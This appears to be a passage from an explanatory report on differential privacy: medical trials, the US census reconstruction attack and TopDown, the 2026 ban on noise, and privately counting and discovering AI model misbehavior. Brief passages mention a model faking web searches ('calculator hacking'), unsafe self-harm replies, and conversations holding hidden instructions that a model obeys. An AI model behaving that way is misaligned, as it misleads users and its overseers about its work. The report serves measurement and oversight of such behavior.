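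Shoham and Ligett found the same pattern when they added noise to real medical data. In a large aspirin trial with 104 heart attacks in one group and 189 in the other, noise at ε = 1 widened the confidence interval for the relative risk by only about 3%. In a 1948 tuberculosis trial, 4 of the 55 patients given streptomycin died, compared with 14 of the 52 in the control group. The confidence interval for the odds ratio (the odds of survival with treatment divided by the odds without it) already had a width of 14 before noise was added. Noise at ε = 1 raised the average width to 1,101, because it sometimes pushed the count of 4 close to zero.

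They conclude that differential privacy reduces accuracy most where the original estimate was already imprecise. This is true for the settings they tested, where ε was between 0.5 and 2 and each person affected only one count, but not in general. A count of 100 has a sampling error of only 10%, but weekly releases or a loose limit on each person's contribution can require so much added noise that the count becomes useless.

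*Differentially private ratio statistics* (2025), an earlier version of their work, gives a rough guide for small counts. A ratio of two noisy counts is very likely to be within 0.1 of the true ratio when both counts are at least 50 and ε is above 1. Shoham and Ligett double the noise on each count to cover the case where one person affects both. This guide is optimistic at the low end of that range. With both counts at 50, their formula gives about an 18% chance of a larger error at ε = 1 and about 2% at ε = 2.

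Other researchers are looking for methods whose error shrinks along with the count. *PREM* (2025) develops guarantees for relative error, because ordinary noise can completely overwhelm the number of people with a rare combination of attributes. But no method can remove the problem for the smallest counts. If a true count of 0 always came out as 0, differential privacy would require a true count of 1 to come out as 0 at least e^(−ε) of the time, which is 37% at ε = 1.

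### Ways to reduce the noise

#### Gaussian noise and tighter accounting

When one user can affect many counts, Gaussian (normally distributed) noise is often smaller than Laplace noise. The Laplace noise required grows with the sum of the sizes of the user's changes to the counts, while the Gaussian noise required grows with the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a user who can change 20 counts by 1 each, the sum is 20 and the square root is about 4.5.

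| Counts published at a total ε of 1 | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Gaussian noise, δ = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One behavior, once | 1.4 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 20 behaviors, once | 28 | 17 | 23 |
| One behavior, weekly for a year | 74 | 27 | 37 |
| 20 behaviors, weekly for a year | 1,471 | 120 | 164 |

The figures assume that each user can change each count by at most 1. Gaussian noise requires a δ above zero. In *The magic of Gaussian noise*, Desfontaines uses δ = 10⁻⁵ and finds that Gaussian noise is smaller than Laplace noise once a person can affect at least 8 statistics. But 10⁻⁵ is too high for a million users, and at δ = 10⁻⁸ the threshold rises to about 13 statistics. For a single overall rate, Laplace noise is clearly better.

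Gaussian noise also produces fewer extreme errors. Desfontaines calculates that in a million draws, about 849 Laplace values will be more than five standard deviations from zero, while probably none of the Gaussian values will. This matters for Wikimedia, which publishes hundreds of thousands of counts a day and does not want to report visitors to pages that had none.

The savings over many releases also depend on how the developer adds up the privacy loss. Simply adding the epsilons assumes the worst case in every release. In *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, Bun and Steinke (2016) proposed a measure called ρ, which also adds up over releases but gives a much smaller total ε when there are many of them. The ε that a given ρ implies depends on δ. Wikimedia's ρ of 0.015 implies ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁷ but 0.72 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so two epsilons are comparable only if their deltas match.

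#### Merging categories

A developer can reduce the noise by publishing fewer categories. If it reports only how many users experienced at least one of the 20 behaviors, the bound falls from 20 to 1 and the Laplace noise falls from 28 to 1.4. With four broader categories, the noise would be 5.7.

Merging behaviors into one category can let common ones hide rare ones. If a developer merged fabricated facts with unsafe replies about self-harm at GPT-5.4's rates (322.3 and 3.7 per 100,000 turns), a tenfold rise in the rate of unsafe replies would raise the combined rate by only about 10%. It is safer to merge behaviors that are about equally common and equally serious.

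The developer can also keep the categories separate and give the rare ones more of the budget. A million turns at these rates would contain about 3,223 fabricated facts, with a sampling error of 57. Giving this count ε = 0.1 would add noise of 14 and raise the total error only to 58. The remaining 0.9 could go to the count of 37 self-harm cases, adding noise of just 1.6. To avoid leaking information, the developer should base the split on public or earlier private figures, not on the exact counts it is about to publish.

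#### Longer windows

Publishing less often makes the noise smaller relative to the count, because the count grows and the noise does not. Suppose the developer replaces its weekly counts with quarterly ones and keeps the total ε of 1 for the year. Each release has ε = 1/4, but a user with one turn a week can now add up to 13 flags to each count. The noise is √2 × 13 / 0.25, or about 74, the same as for the weekly counts. The expected count rises from 100 to 1,300, so the noise falls from 74% of the count to 6%.

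Adding up 13 noisy weekly counts would give a much less accurate quarterly total, with noise of 265, or 20%. A developer therefore has to decide in advance whether it needs weekly figures. If it chooses quarterly ones, it may learn of a problem three months late or not at all. If the behavior becomes twice as common for one week, the quarterly count rises by only 100, little more than the count's total standard error of 82.

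#### Secret random samples

Most developers grade only a small share of their traffic, and this gives users extra protection if nobody outside can tell whose turns are in the sample. If each user has a probability q of selection and the developer adds noise at ε to the sample's counts, the guarantee for the whole population is

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

Suppose the million turns are a 1% sample from 100 million users. With noise of 1.4, which gives ε = 1 within the sample, ε′ is about 0.017. If the developer draws a new sample every week, the total privacy loss over a year's 52 releases is about 0.89, so it can publish the count weekly with noise of 1.4 instead of 74. The sampling error is larger than if the developer graded everyone, but the cost of grading would usually force it to sample anyway.

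Sampling helps much less when ε is large. Desfontaines gives the example of an energy project that sampled 12.4% of records and started from ε = 6.8. The project's report gave the new ε as 0.843, the product of the two numbers, but the correct value is 4.72.

Google used random sampling to study how people make images with its chatbot Gemini. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2.1 million conversations with a total ε of at most 0.04, which is very strict, although the privacy unit is one conversation, not one user. The researchers could still describe broad patterns, such as the share of requests in each category that involved people. But the noise prevented precise comparisons of measures such as the number of words per conversation, and they dropped all clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. The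 study shows that strong protection still allows useful summaries of common activities. A behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would produce about 210 cases in a sample of that size, and far fewer in any one cluster.

### Reporting the remaining noise

Whatever noise remains, the developer can state its size without weakening the guarantee, since the protection does not depend on keeping B or ε secret. Readers can then calculate an interval that includes both kinds of error. For a published count c, an approximate 95% interval is

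c ± 1.96 · √(c + 2B²/ε²).

Suppose the true expected count is 100 and the developer publishes 130 in a week when ε is 1/52. An interval based only on sampling error would run from 108 to 152 and miss the true value. The correct interval, which also accounts for the privacy noise, runs from below zero to 276. It is too wide to be very useful, but it keeps readers from mistaking noise for a 30% increase.

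The formula assumes a normal distribution, so it is less reliable when Laplace noise dominates. It is also less reliable when c is close to zero. A noisy count can be negative, and the developer should publish negative counts unchanged, because replacing them with zero biases averages upward. If the developer publishes only rounded or corrected rates, readers cannot calculate the interval themselves.

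## What did the US census dispute show about noise and small groups?

The US Census Bureau added differentially private noise to most of the detailed results of the 2020 census, and the dispute that followed is the largest public test of the method. The errors were small for large places and groups but could be serious for tiny ones. Much of the systematic error came from adjustments the Bureau made afterwards to make the tables look like ordinary counts, rather than from the noise itself. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned noise altogether. The Bureau now has to protect small groups mainly by publishing less about them.

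### Why the Bureau gave up swapping

In the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, the Bureau relied on swapping. It exchanged the records of some households with those of similar households nearby, as Georgetown CCF's *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) explains. The Bureau kept the share of swapped households secret. The number of people in each census block, the smallest area in the tables and often a city block, stayed exact.

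Swapping left the tables vulnerable to a reconstruction attack, which works backwards from published totals to individual records. Suppose a block has three residents. A table of sex by age shows one man over 65, one woman in her thirties and one girl under five. A table of race by sex shows one White male and two Asian females. Together, the tables reveal the sex, age group and race of each resident. An attacker with a commercial database of names, addresses, ages and sexes can then match a name to each record and learn that person's race.

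The Bureau ran this attack on its own 2010 tables. John Abowd, then its chief scientist, described the results in a court declaration in April 2021. The Bureau reconstructed a record for each of the 308.7 million people counted, giving block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. About 46% of these records matched a real one exactly, and 71% matched if the age could be off by a year. It then linked the records to commercial databases, which produced names for about 138 million of them. The names were correct for 52 million records, or 17% of the population. Abowd estimated that the number could reach 179 million with better outside data.

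#### How many matches were luck?

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, who study population data at the University of Minnesota, objected that the Bureau had no control group. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), they invented people with random ages and sexes and placed them on blocks. About 53% matched a real resident of the same block on both. They then gave everyone the most common race and ethnicity on the block, which is right about 78% of the time. By chance alone, then, about

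0.53 × 0.78 ≈ 41%

of the invented records would match on everything, not far below the Bureau's 46%.

A strong objection to the headline figure is that an attacker who gets 52 million names right out of 138 million is wrong 62% of the time and may not know which names are right.

The Bureau gave its fullest answer in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023), by Abowd and colleagues. They showed that an attacker using only published tables could verify that the reconstruction was perfect in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, when ages were grouped into the ranges used for block tables. The team looked at 3.4 million people in these blocks who were each the only person of their age and sex on their block and did not share its most common race and ethnicity. The attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

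Chance cannot explain that result, because guessing the most common race on the block is by definition wrong for all of these people. The two sides were partly measuring different things. Ruggles and Van Riper showed that most matches reveal little beyond what one could guess from the neighborhood, and the Bureau showed that the remaining matches involve people who differ from their neighbors.

How much harm follows is less clear. Ruggles and other critics pointed out in 2019 that there was no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's census answers. Still, the law forbids the Bureau from publishing data that identify individuals, whether or not anyone has exploited the data.

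### How TopDown works

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with the TopDown algorithm, which adds noise to counts at six main levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts (neighborhoods of a few thousand people), block groups and blocks.

Measuring each level separately keeps the totals for large areas accurate. Suppose a county has 10,000 blocks and the noise on each block has a standard deviation of 5. Adding up the blocks gives a county total with an error of about 5 × √10,000 = 500. Also measuring the county directly, with the same amount of noise, reduces the error to about 5.

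The Census Bureau adds no noise to some figures. In 2020 these included each state's population, which determines its seats in Congress, and the number of housing units in each block. They also included the number of dormitories, prisons and other group quarters of each type.

The program then finds national figures that fit the noisy measurements, followed by state figures that add up to the national ones, and so on down to the blocks. At each level, it requires every count to be zero or a positive whole number.

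For the redistricting data, which states use to draw voting districts, the Bureau set the total ε at 19.61, of which 17.14 covered data about people and the rest covered housing. An earlier test version had used 12.2, and the Bureau raised the figure after complaints about accuracy. In the worst case, 17.14 is a weak limit, because it allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of up to e^17.14, or about 28 million. The practical protection is better than this worst case, because the program spreads the budget over many levels and tables, and each block count uses only a small part of it. But the Bureau could no longer claim the strong formal guarantee that a low ε gives.

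### How removing negative counts moves people

A group with one member can easily have a noisy count of −2. The Bureau could not publish negative counts, so TopDown searches for non-negative numbers that add up to the required total and are as close as possible to the noisy counts.

Suppose a county has four groups with one member each and six groups with 100 each. The noise adds 3 to the counts of two of the one-person groups and subtracts 3 from the counts of the other two. For simplicity, the counts for the large groups stay the same.

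| Group | True count | After noise | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny group A | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Tiny group B | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Tiny group C | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Tiny group D | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Each of six large groups | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Total | 604 | 604 | 604 |

Raising the two negative counts to zero adds four nonexistent people to the total. To restore the total, the program subtracts half a person from each of the eight groups that still have positive counts. Together, the tiny groups grow from 4 members to 7, an increase of 75%, while the large groups lose 0.5%. This example leaves out the final step, rounding to whole numbers.

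The noise added as much as it took away, on average. The bias comes only from the adjustment, which removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones. Averaging over many tiny groups would normally cancel the noise, but it cannot cancel this bias.

The Bureau released the first public test data in October 2019. In one extreme case, Kalawao County in Hawaii had 90 residents in the 2010 census and 716 in the test version. The Bureau later changed the program and raised ε, which made such errors much smaller.

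### What the accuracy studies found

*The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021), by Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, is the best-known critical study. They drew simulated voting districts with test data at ε = 12.2 and compared them with the original 2010 figures. The test data systematically undercounted precincts with a mix of races or of Democrats and Republicans. One likely reason is that the Bureau had tuned the program to be accurate about the largest racial group in each area. These errors do not cancel when a mapmaker joins many mixed precincts into one district. The team concluded that districts drawn with the data would probably break the equal-population rule as courts then interpreted it.

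They also found that they could predict individuals' race from names and addresses about as well with the noisy data as before. This is weaker evidence against differential privacy than it may seem, because the method is not designed to prevent such predictions. A prediction based on a surname and the makeup of a neighborhood would work even if the person had not answered the census, like the inference about the smoker in Dwork and colleagues' example.

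Other researchers found much smaller effects. In *Census TopDown* (2021), Cohen, Duchin and colleagues studied redistricting in Texas and found that mapmakers could still balance populations and detect racially polarized voting. Wright and Irimata, two of the Bureau's statisticians, found that the share of an area's largest demographic group stayed within 5 percentage points of the swapped data at least 95% of the time if the area was large enough. The minimum was about 450 to 499 people for block groups and 200 to 249 for towns and similar places, but most blocks are far smaller.

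The disagreement is partly about timing, because the Bureau kept changing the program, and partly about size. Kenny and several of the same colleagues returned to the question in *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (2024). By then the Bureau had published the noisy counts from before the adjustments, so the team could separate errors caused by the noise from errors caused by the adjustments. They found the unadjusted counts too noisy to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. TopDown's adjustments removed much of this noise and brought accuracy close to that of swapping. Errors from both methods were generally no larger than other census errors, but they could be substantial in places with few residents.

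The adjustment that creates bias in tiny groups also makes most counts more accurate, because it combines information from several geographic levels. A block's noisy count is a poor estimate on its own, but the program can improve it by using the approximate population of the surrounding tract.

#### Native populations and other small groups

Early tests produced inaccurate totals for reservations because their boundaries cut across counties and tracts, so the program had to add up many small noisy pieces. The Bureau then gave tribal areas within each state their own branch of the hierarchy, which lets the program measure them directly without any extra privacy budget.

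The counts for these groups also had errors that didn't come from noise. Based on a follow-up survey, the Bureau estimated that the 2020 census missed 5.64% of Native Americans living on reservations, which would be about 60 people for a reservation with 1,000 counted residents. A privacy error of 10 would be small by comparison, but it would be large for many of the counts in a table of residents by age and sex, which are far below 1,000.

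Steed, Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for school funding in *Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* (2022). Ordinary errors in the poverty estimates behind one federal program misdirected about $1.06 billion in a year. Adding noise at ε = 0.1, a far stricter privacy setting than the Bureau's, raised this by about $50 million, or roughly 5%. The increase matters more to a small district with few poor children than this average suggests.

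#### Impossible results

Some of the 2020 results were visibly wrong. William O'Hare, a demographer who studies how children are counted, found more than 160,000 blocks that had children but no adults, compared with 82 in the 2010 data. TopDown had added noise to adults and children separately, and it did not require children to live with an adult. The Bureau advised users to combine blocks before drawing conclusions.

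Such results damaged trust more than an average error could. In *Differential Perspectives* (2022), danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy argued that users had long treated census figures as exact, although every census contains errors and swapping had altered records for decades. The Bureau described the new noise openly, so people learned about the uncertainty and the privacy method at the same time and blamed the method for the uncertainty.

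### Alabama's lawsuit

Alabama sued in March 2021, before the redistricting data came out. The state argued that the law entitled it to real population counts and that noise would make its districts unequal. That June, a three-judge federal court refused to block the method, ruling that any harm from unreleased figures was speculative. Alabama dropped the case a few months later. States went on to draw their districts with the noisy data, as Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports.

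So no court decided whether noise is lawful, and a later lawsuit has not settled the question either. In September 2025, Republican groups in Florida and Representative Byron Donalds challenged both differential privacy and the Bureau's method of filling in missing residents of group quarters. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, a three-judge court dismissed the case on February 3, 2026 because it was filed too late. The court dismissed a new complaint on July 7 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a sufficient injury of their own to sue over. The plaintiffs appealed, and the Supreme Court docketed the case on August 18, according to its *No. 26-205* (2026). By then the Bureau's critics had already won a broader victory by other means.

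### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce issued an order covering all statistical products published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles figures such as gross domestic product. The order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), calls any use of noise "inconsistent with the Department's policies" and ranks the remaining methods. The first choice is coarsening, which means publishing less detail by rounding, grouping or using ranges. Suppression, or withholding a figure, is a last resort for when the law forbids coarsening or coarsening would ruin the statistic.

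The order defines noise as random values added to entries in a dataset, but officials read the ban more broadly. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) lists swapping and synthetic data among the forbidden methods, so the Bureau cannot return to the practice it followed from 1990 to 2010 either. The ban applies only to new products, and it exempts research papers that do not represent the Bureau's position.

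| Product | Expected effect of the ban |
|---|---|
| State population totals | None from noise: the 2020 totals had none |
| 2030 redistricting data | New design needed; test data due in mid-2027 |
| American Community Survey | Gradual change of methods, complete by 2029 |
| County Business Patterns | Alternatives under study |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |

#### Reasons for the ban

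The order makes accurate and objective information the department's main goal, but cites no evidence that noise had damaged any particular statistic. A department spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's figures, but NPR received no examples when it asked for them.

Bureau officials explained the decision further at a statistics conference on August 2. According to *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026), they said noise changes statistics in ways that are hard to explain to users. They also called the balance between detail, accuracy and confidentiality a policy choice, and said accuracy now came first.

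A statistical agency depends on public trust, so it may sensibly prefer vague figures to wrong ones. A coarsened figure such as "fewer than 10 residents" is less informative than a count, but it is true. If noise changes a town's count from 12 to 7, the mayor can see that the published figure is wrong.

Several audience members replied that whether to put accuracy first is a policy question, but which statistical method to use is a technical one. Others objected that the department had skipped outside review. Jarosz and colleagues also report that leaked plans for the 2030 census cite the order as a reason to stop asking about race and ethnicity. Officials denied a political aim, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

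Members of Congress had tried to end the Bureau's use of differential privacy before the order. A House bill, H.R. 5156, would require the Bureau to stop using it six months after enactment and explain how it would protect people instead, according to congress.wiki. The site lists no action on the bill after September 4, 2025. An order is easier to issue than a law, but also easier for a later administration to revoke.

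#### What the Bureau can no longer publish

Talking Points Memo, citing attendees' notes, reports that officials at the same conference conceded that the Bureau would have to stop publishing some data it had released in the past. One official acknowledged that small populations are the hardest to protect and that privacy methods hurt them most.

The Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said federal confidentiality law still forbids publishing data from which someone could identify individuals, including by reconstruction. If the Bureau can't add noise and can't allow reconstruction, it has to publish fewer or less detailed figures. The officials noted that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. It had less detail on race, no count of voting-age residents, and block data for only some areas.

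Abowd expects most mapmakers to find such data unusable. He has a stake in the question because he led the adoption of TopDown, but the officials' own description of the 1980 file supports his view. Beth Jarosz, also vice president of the Association of Public Data Users, warned that the Bureau might be unable to publish data for counties with only a few hundred people. Five data and population organizations argued in PAA's *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) that the result would be less privacy, less usable data or both. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, add that the Bureau had already called standards like those of 1980 insufficient after simulating attacks.

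The order's first practical effect was to delay publication. On August 4 the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no release date for the 2025 one-year estimates from the American Community Survey, its large annual survey of households, because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, asked the Commerce Secretary to resolve the problem. The estimates appeared on October 29. The Census Bureau (2026) kept its usual population thresholds of 65,000 for the main tables and 20,000 for a simpler set, so the order did not remove places by raising the threshold. We can learn little from this about the 2030 census, however, because the hard case is publishing data on small populations, and these estimates already exclude small places.

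The more detailed five-year estimates cover much smaller places. On December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward releasing them in January 2027. They will combine four years of data protected by the old methods with one year protected by the new ones, so the new methods' full effect on small places won't appear until the 2029 data.

### Rounding and suppression compared with noise

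Rounding also introduces error, although the ban's supporters treat coarsening as the accurate alternative to noise. If a developer rounds misbehavior counts to the nearest 10, a true count of 4 becomes 0 and a count of 16 becomes 20. Across many counts, the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 2.9, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise at ε = 1 when each user can change only one count by 1.

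Rounding can also reveal a person's data. Suppose a table gives the number of users who received unsafe advice about self-harm, rounded to the nearest 5. An outsider already knows of seven affected users and knows that Maria is the only other user who could have been affected. Seven rounds to 5 and eight rounds to 10, so the published figure reveals whether Maria was affected. If the outsider had known of six affected users, the figure would have been 5 either way and rounding would have hidden her, but neither she nor the developer can know in advance what an outsider knows.

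Officials said the order still permits some random methods, including probabilistic rounding. For example, a count of 4 might be rounded to 5 four times out of five and to 0 otherwise, which is correct on average. This is unpredictable in much the same way as noise, but it does not satisfy differential privacy, because a true 5 always stays at 5 and a published 0 therefore proves that the count was below 5.

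Readers can sometimes work out a suppressed figure by subtraction, as with Clio's clusters. Suppose a developer reports that 200 users were affected, 150 writing in English and 46 in Spanish, but withholds the figure of 4 for Icelandic. To keep that figure secret, the developer must also hide another, such as the Spanish one, even though that group is large enough to publish safely. Every extra breakdown by age, country or model version creates more subtractions to block. Abowd and colleagues found that suppression strong enough to stop reconstruction would have destroyed the 2020 redistricting data.

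Suppression also hides problems in the small groups where they may be worst. If a language has 1,000 graded turns, each from a different user, and the developer withholds counts below 10, readers will see no count until the model misbehaves in 1% of replies. That is 100 times an overall rate of 10 per 100,000. If the developer added noise of 1.4 instead, a count of 8 or 9 would stand out clearly.

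For counts of 0 to 3, publishing a noisy figure is not much better or worse than withholding it. Readers learn almost nothing from a noisy figure, and from a withheld one they learn that the count is small. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that banning noise does not remove the trade-off it was meant to manage. Under the order, small places will see more gaps in the census tables instead of more errors.

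### Applying the census experience to misbehavior rates

#### Negative counts

Adjusting negative counts, as the Bureau did, is the easiest mistake to avoid. Suppose a developer publishes counts for 200 rarely used languages, none of which had any cases. The developer adds noise at ε = 1, and each user can affect only one count, by at most 1. About half of the noisy counts will be negative. If the developer replaces these with zero, the published counts will average about 0.5, and the 200 languages together will appear to have about 100 cases. With 1,000 graded turns in each language, that is an apparent rate of 50 per 100,000, although the true rate is zero.

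If the developer also forces the counts for each language to add up to an exact overall count, the false cases added to rare languages are subtracted from the common ones. The model will then look slightly safer in English and much worse in rare languages than it really is. A safety team might spend weeks investigating a problem created by the arithmetic.

The Census Bureau had to accept some of this bias because laws and computer systems required whole numbers of people. A developer reporting misbehavior doesn't have that constraint, so it can publish the raw noisy counts for analysts, including the negative ones, and a separate adjusted table for everyone else. It can also measure important groups directly, as the Bureau did for tribal areas, instead of adding up noisy counts for smaller groups.

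#### Explaining the noise

Developers should also expect trouble explaining noisy figures to the public, as the Bureau had. A table that shows −2 users harmed by bad advice looks like a mistake, and a newspaper that reports a noisy 7 as seven real people will have to correct it. An uncertainty interval beside each figure would help, as would a trial release on public conversations, where outsiders could compare the noisy results with the exact ones. The trials the Bureau published with 2010 data caused much of the early alarm, but they also exposed errors like Kalawao County's in time to fix them.

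A regulator could unintentionally repeat the Department of Commerce's choice by requiring developers to report exact counts while forbidding them to expose any user. Developers would then have to withhold the counts for small groups or merge those groups. The resulting figures would be accurate for English speakers but missing for many speakers of other languages.

#### Samples and complete counts

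One feature of the census that does not carry over to measuring AI misbehavior is the need for exact legal totals. Seats in Congress depend on state populations, and districts must have nearly equal numbers of people, so an error of a few dozen can lead to a lawsuit. Nobody allocates anything based on whether a misbehavior rate is 10.0 or 10.3 per 100,000, and sampling and grader error are usually much larger than that difference.

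The census also tries to count everyone, so an attacker can assume that a particular neighbor is in the data. An attacker can't assume this about a secret random sample of conversations, so in this respect a misbehavior rate is more like the American Community Survey than the census. The developer loses this advantage if it grades all its traffic, which is tempting when a behavior is so rare that a sample would miss it.

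The reconstruction attack is also less of a threat here. The Bureau published billions of figures about 309 million people, with many overlapping tables for each block. A report on 20 behaviors in 50 languages contains only 1,000 figures, far too few to reconstruct a million users' records. A count of 1 could still expose the person it describes, and the information would usually be more sensitive than the race and approximate age in census records, which most people's neighbors already know. For example, it could reveal that someone asked a chatbot about suicide.

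## Can unknown kinds of misbehavior be found under differential privacy?

Under differential privacy, a developer can discover a kind of misbehavior it didn't list in advance, but only after enough people have been affected. At ε = 1, discovery requires about 15 affected users in the sample under good conditions and several hundred under worse ones. Tools that search conversations for new topics also tend to miss the rare ones first, and a new kind of misbehavior often starts out rare.

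### Why a category's name can expose someone

Counting listed behaviors is simpler because the developer writes the list before looking at any data. The developer can then publish a noisy count for every category, including those with no cases, so a category's presence in the table reveals nothing about the conversations. But the name of an unlisted behavior comes from the conversations. Suppose a model labels anything odd in each reply, and one label is "pretends to be the user's late husband". If only Maria's conversation produced that label, publishing it reveals what happened in her conversation, however much noise the developer adds to the count.

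OpenAI's audit, which found calculator hacking, searches replies directly and offers no formal privacy guarantee. A developer needs a private method if its analysts should not learn about individual conversations, or if it wants to publish new categories under differential privacy.

The usual method is private partition selection, where a partition is a category. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) defines the task as releasing as many items as possible from an unknown and possibly infinite collection, while protecting everything each user contributed. The simplest solution dates from 2009, according to Desfontaines's PhD thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*. The developer counts the distinct users in each category, adds noise to each count, and publishes only the categories whose noisy count exceeds a fixed threshold. According to *Optimal partition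 selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026), the developer can also publish those categories' noisy counts without any further loss of privacy.

### How many users a new behavior must reach

Liu and colleagues give a formula for the threshold τ. If each user can appear in at most k categories, and ε′ = ε/k and δ′ = δ/k, then

τ = (1/ε′) · ln[(e^ε′ + 2δ′ − 1) / ((e^ε′ + 1)δ′)],

rounded up. The noise is a whole number between −τ and τ from a version of the Laplace distribution. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and one category per user, τ is 14.

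| Users affected | Chance that the category appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00004% |
| 5 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 14 | 27% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 17 | 96% |
| 29 or more | 100% |

If a behavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns, the developer should find about 15 cases by grading one turn from each of 150,000 users. The behavior then has slightly more than an even chance of appearing, and with 230,000 users the chance rises to about 96%.

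A cleverer rule could not do much better. Let π(n) be the chance of publishing a category with n users. A category with no users does not exist, so π(0) = 0, and differential privacy requires

π(n) ≤ e^ε · π(n − 1) + δ.

The first user can raise the chance of publishing a category to at most one in a million, and each further user can multiply that chance by at most about 2.7. Desfontaines's thesis derives the rule that raises the chance as fast as differential privacy allows. At these settings, that rule would publish a category with 14 users 70% of the time, but one with 10 users only 1.3% of the time. If δ were zero, no rule could publish a new category.

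The threshold rises steeply when users can appear in several categories or when the developer repeats the search.

| Setting (ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and one category per user unless stated) | Threshold | Users to sample for an even chance, at 10 cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 14 | 150,000 |
| δ = 10⁻⁸ | 18 | 190,000 |
| Five categories per user | 66 | 670,000 |
| ε = 0.1 | 109 | 1.1 million |
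| Weekly searches for a year, same total ε and δ | 683 | 6.8 million |

At the rate OpenAI observed for GPT-5.4, a sample of 700,000 turns would contain about 246 cases of calculator hacking. If each came from a different user and all had the same label, they would pass every threshold in the table except the weekly one. Detecting a behavior that occurs only in a language with 1% of traffic would require a sample 100 times larger than the table suggests.

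### New words on phone keyboards

Google uses private discovery to find words that people type on its phone keyboard, Gboard, but that are missing from the keyboard's dictionary. Nobody can list these words in advance, and a rare one may be part of an address or a phone number.

*Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version that built words one character at a time. Once the server knew that "COV" was a common beginning, a phone whose owner had typed "COVID-19" would report only "COVI", with noise added. The search covered 15 million users of US English. A word that people had typed fewer than 45 times had at most a 5% chance of release. The discovered words, which included "dragonborn" and "yayyy", accounted for 16.8% of the unknown words that a test group typed. Much of the rest was presumably typing errors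 and private text that the system should not reveal.

The search ran twice, and the second pass ignored words found in the first. In trials with rare known words, splitting the same number of users between two passes raised coverage from 83.1% to 92.1%. A developer looking for new misbehavior could likewise exclude behaviors it already counts, so they do not take up each user's limited contribution.

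*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes a newer version in which phones send encrypted words to a trusted execution environment. Software in that environment limits each phone's contribution, adds noise to the word counts and releases only words whose counts exceed a threshold. The new version found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, whereas the older method took weeks and often failed in languages with few users. Its privacy guarantee is ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week.

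Google's announcement does not give the threshold. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula above would set it at 21 if each phone could contribute one word and at 205 if each could contribute ten.

Words are an easy case because everyone who types "yayyy" produces the same string. But a model describing the same misbehavior may write "fake web search" for one conversation and "browser used as calculator" for another. If 100 affected users are split evenly among ten such labels, each label has only 10 users and a 0.5% chance of appearing. The developer must therefore group descriptions by meaning, privately, before counting them.

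### How Urania works

Google's Urania groups conversations with a differentially private form of k-means. As in Clio, a language model first summarizes each conversation, and a second model turns the summary into a list of numbers. The private k-means then finds the center of each cluster. Unlike ordinary k-means, it releases only the centers and not which conversation belongs to which cluster, so Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest center internally.

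Next, Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a minimum. It samples conversations from the remaining clusters, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones. If an empty cluster passes the size test because of noise, it gets random keywords. Finally, a language model writes a title and a two-sentence description of each cluster from the keywords alone.

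Urania's privacy proof does not depend on how well the language models behave. One conversation can add at most one point to the clustering, one unit to a cluster's size and five keywords to the counts. The noise is large enough to hide any point and any choice of keywords, so the guarantee holds even if a conversation contains hidden instructions that the model obeys. The last model sees only keywords that already have this protection, and further processing of a differentially private result cannot weaken its guarantee, as Knop and Liu (2025) explain in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*. A bad model can make the descriptions wrong in either Urania or Clio, but in Clio it can also make them leak private information.

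The keyword list also needs protection, because a word taken from a single conversation could expose its author. Liu and colleagues tested lists drawn from public conversations and lists drawn from the private ones by partition selection. In one private version, a model proposes three to five keywords per conversation, a threshold removes those that too few conversations share, and a model cuts the several thousand that remain to about 200. The instructions for that last step favor common and representative words, so a keyword for a rare misbehavior could pass the privacy threshold and still be dropped.

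### Why good summaries can hide lost topics

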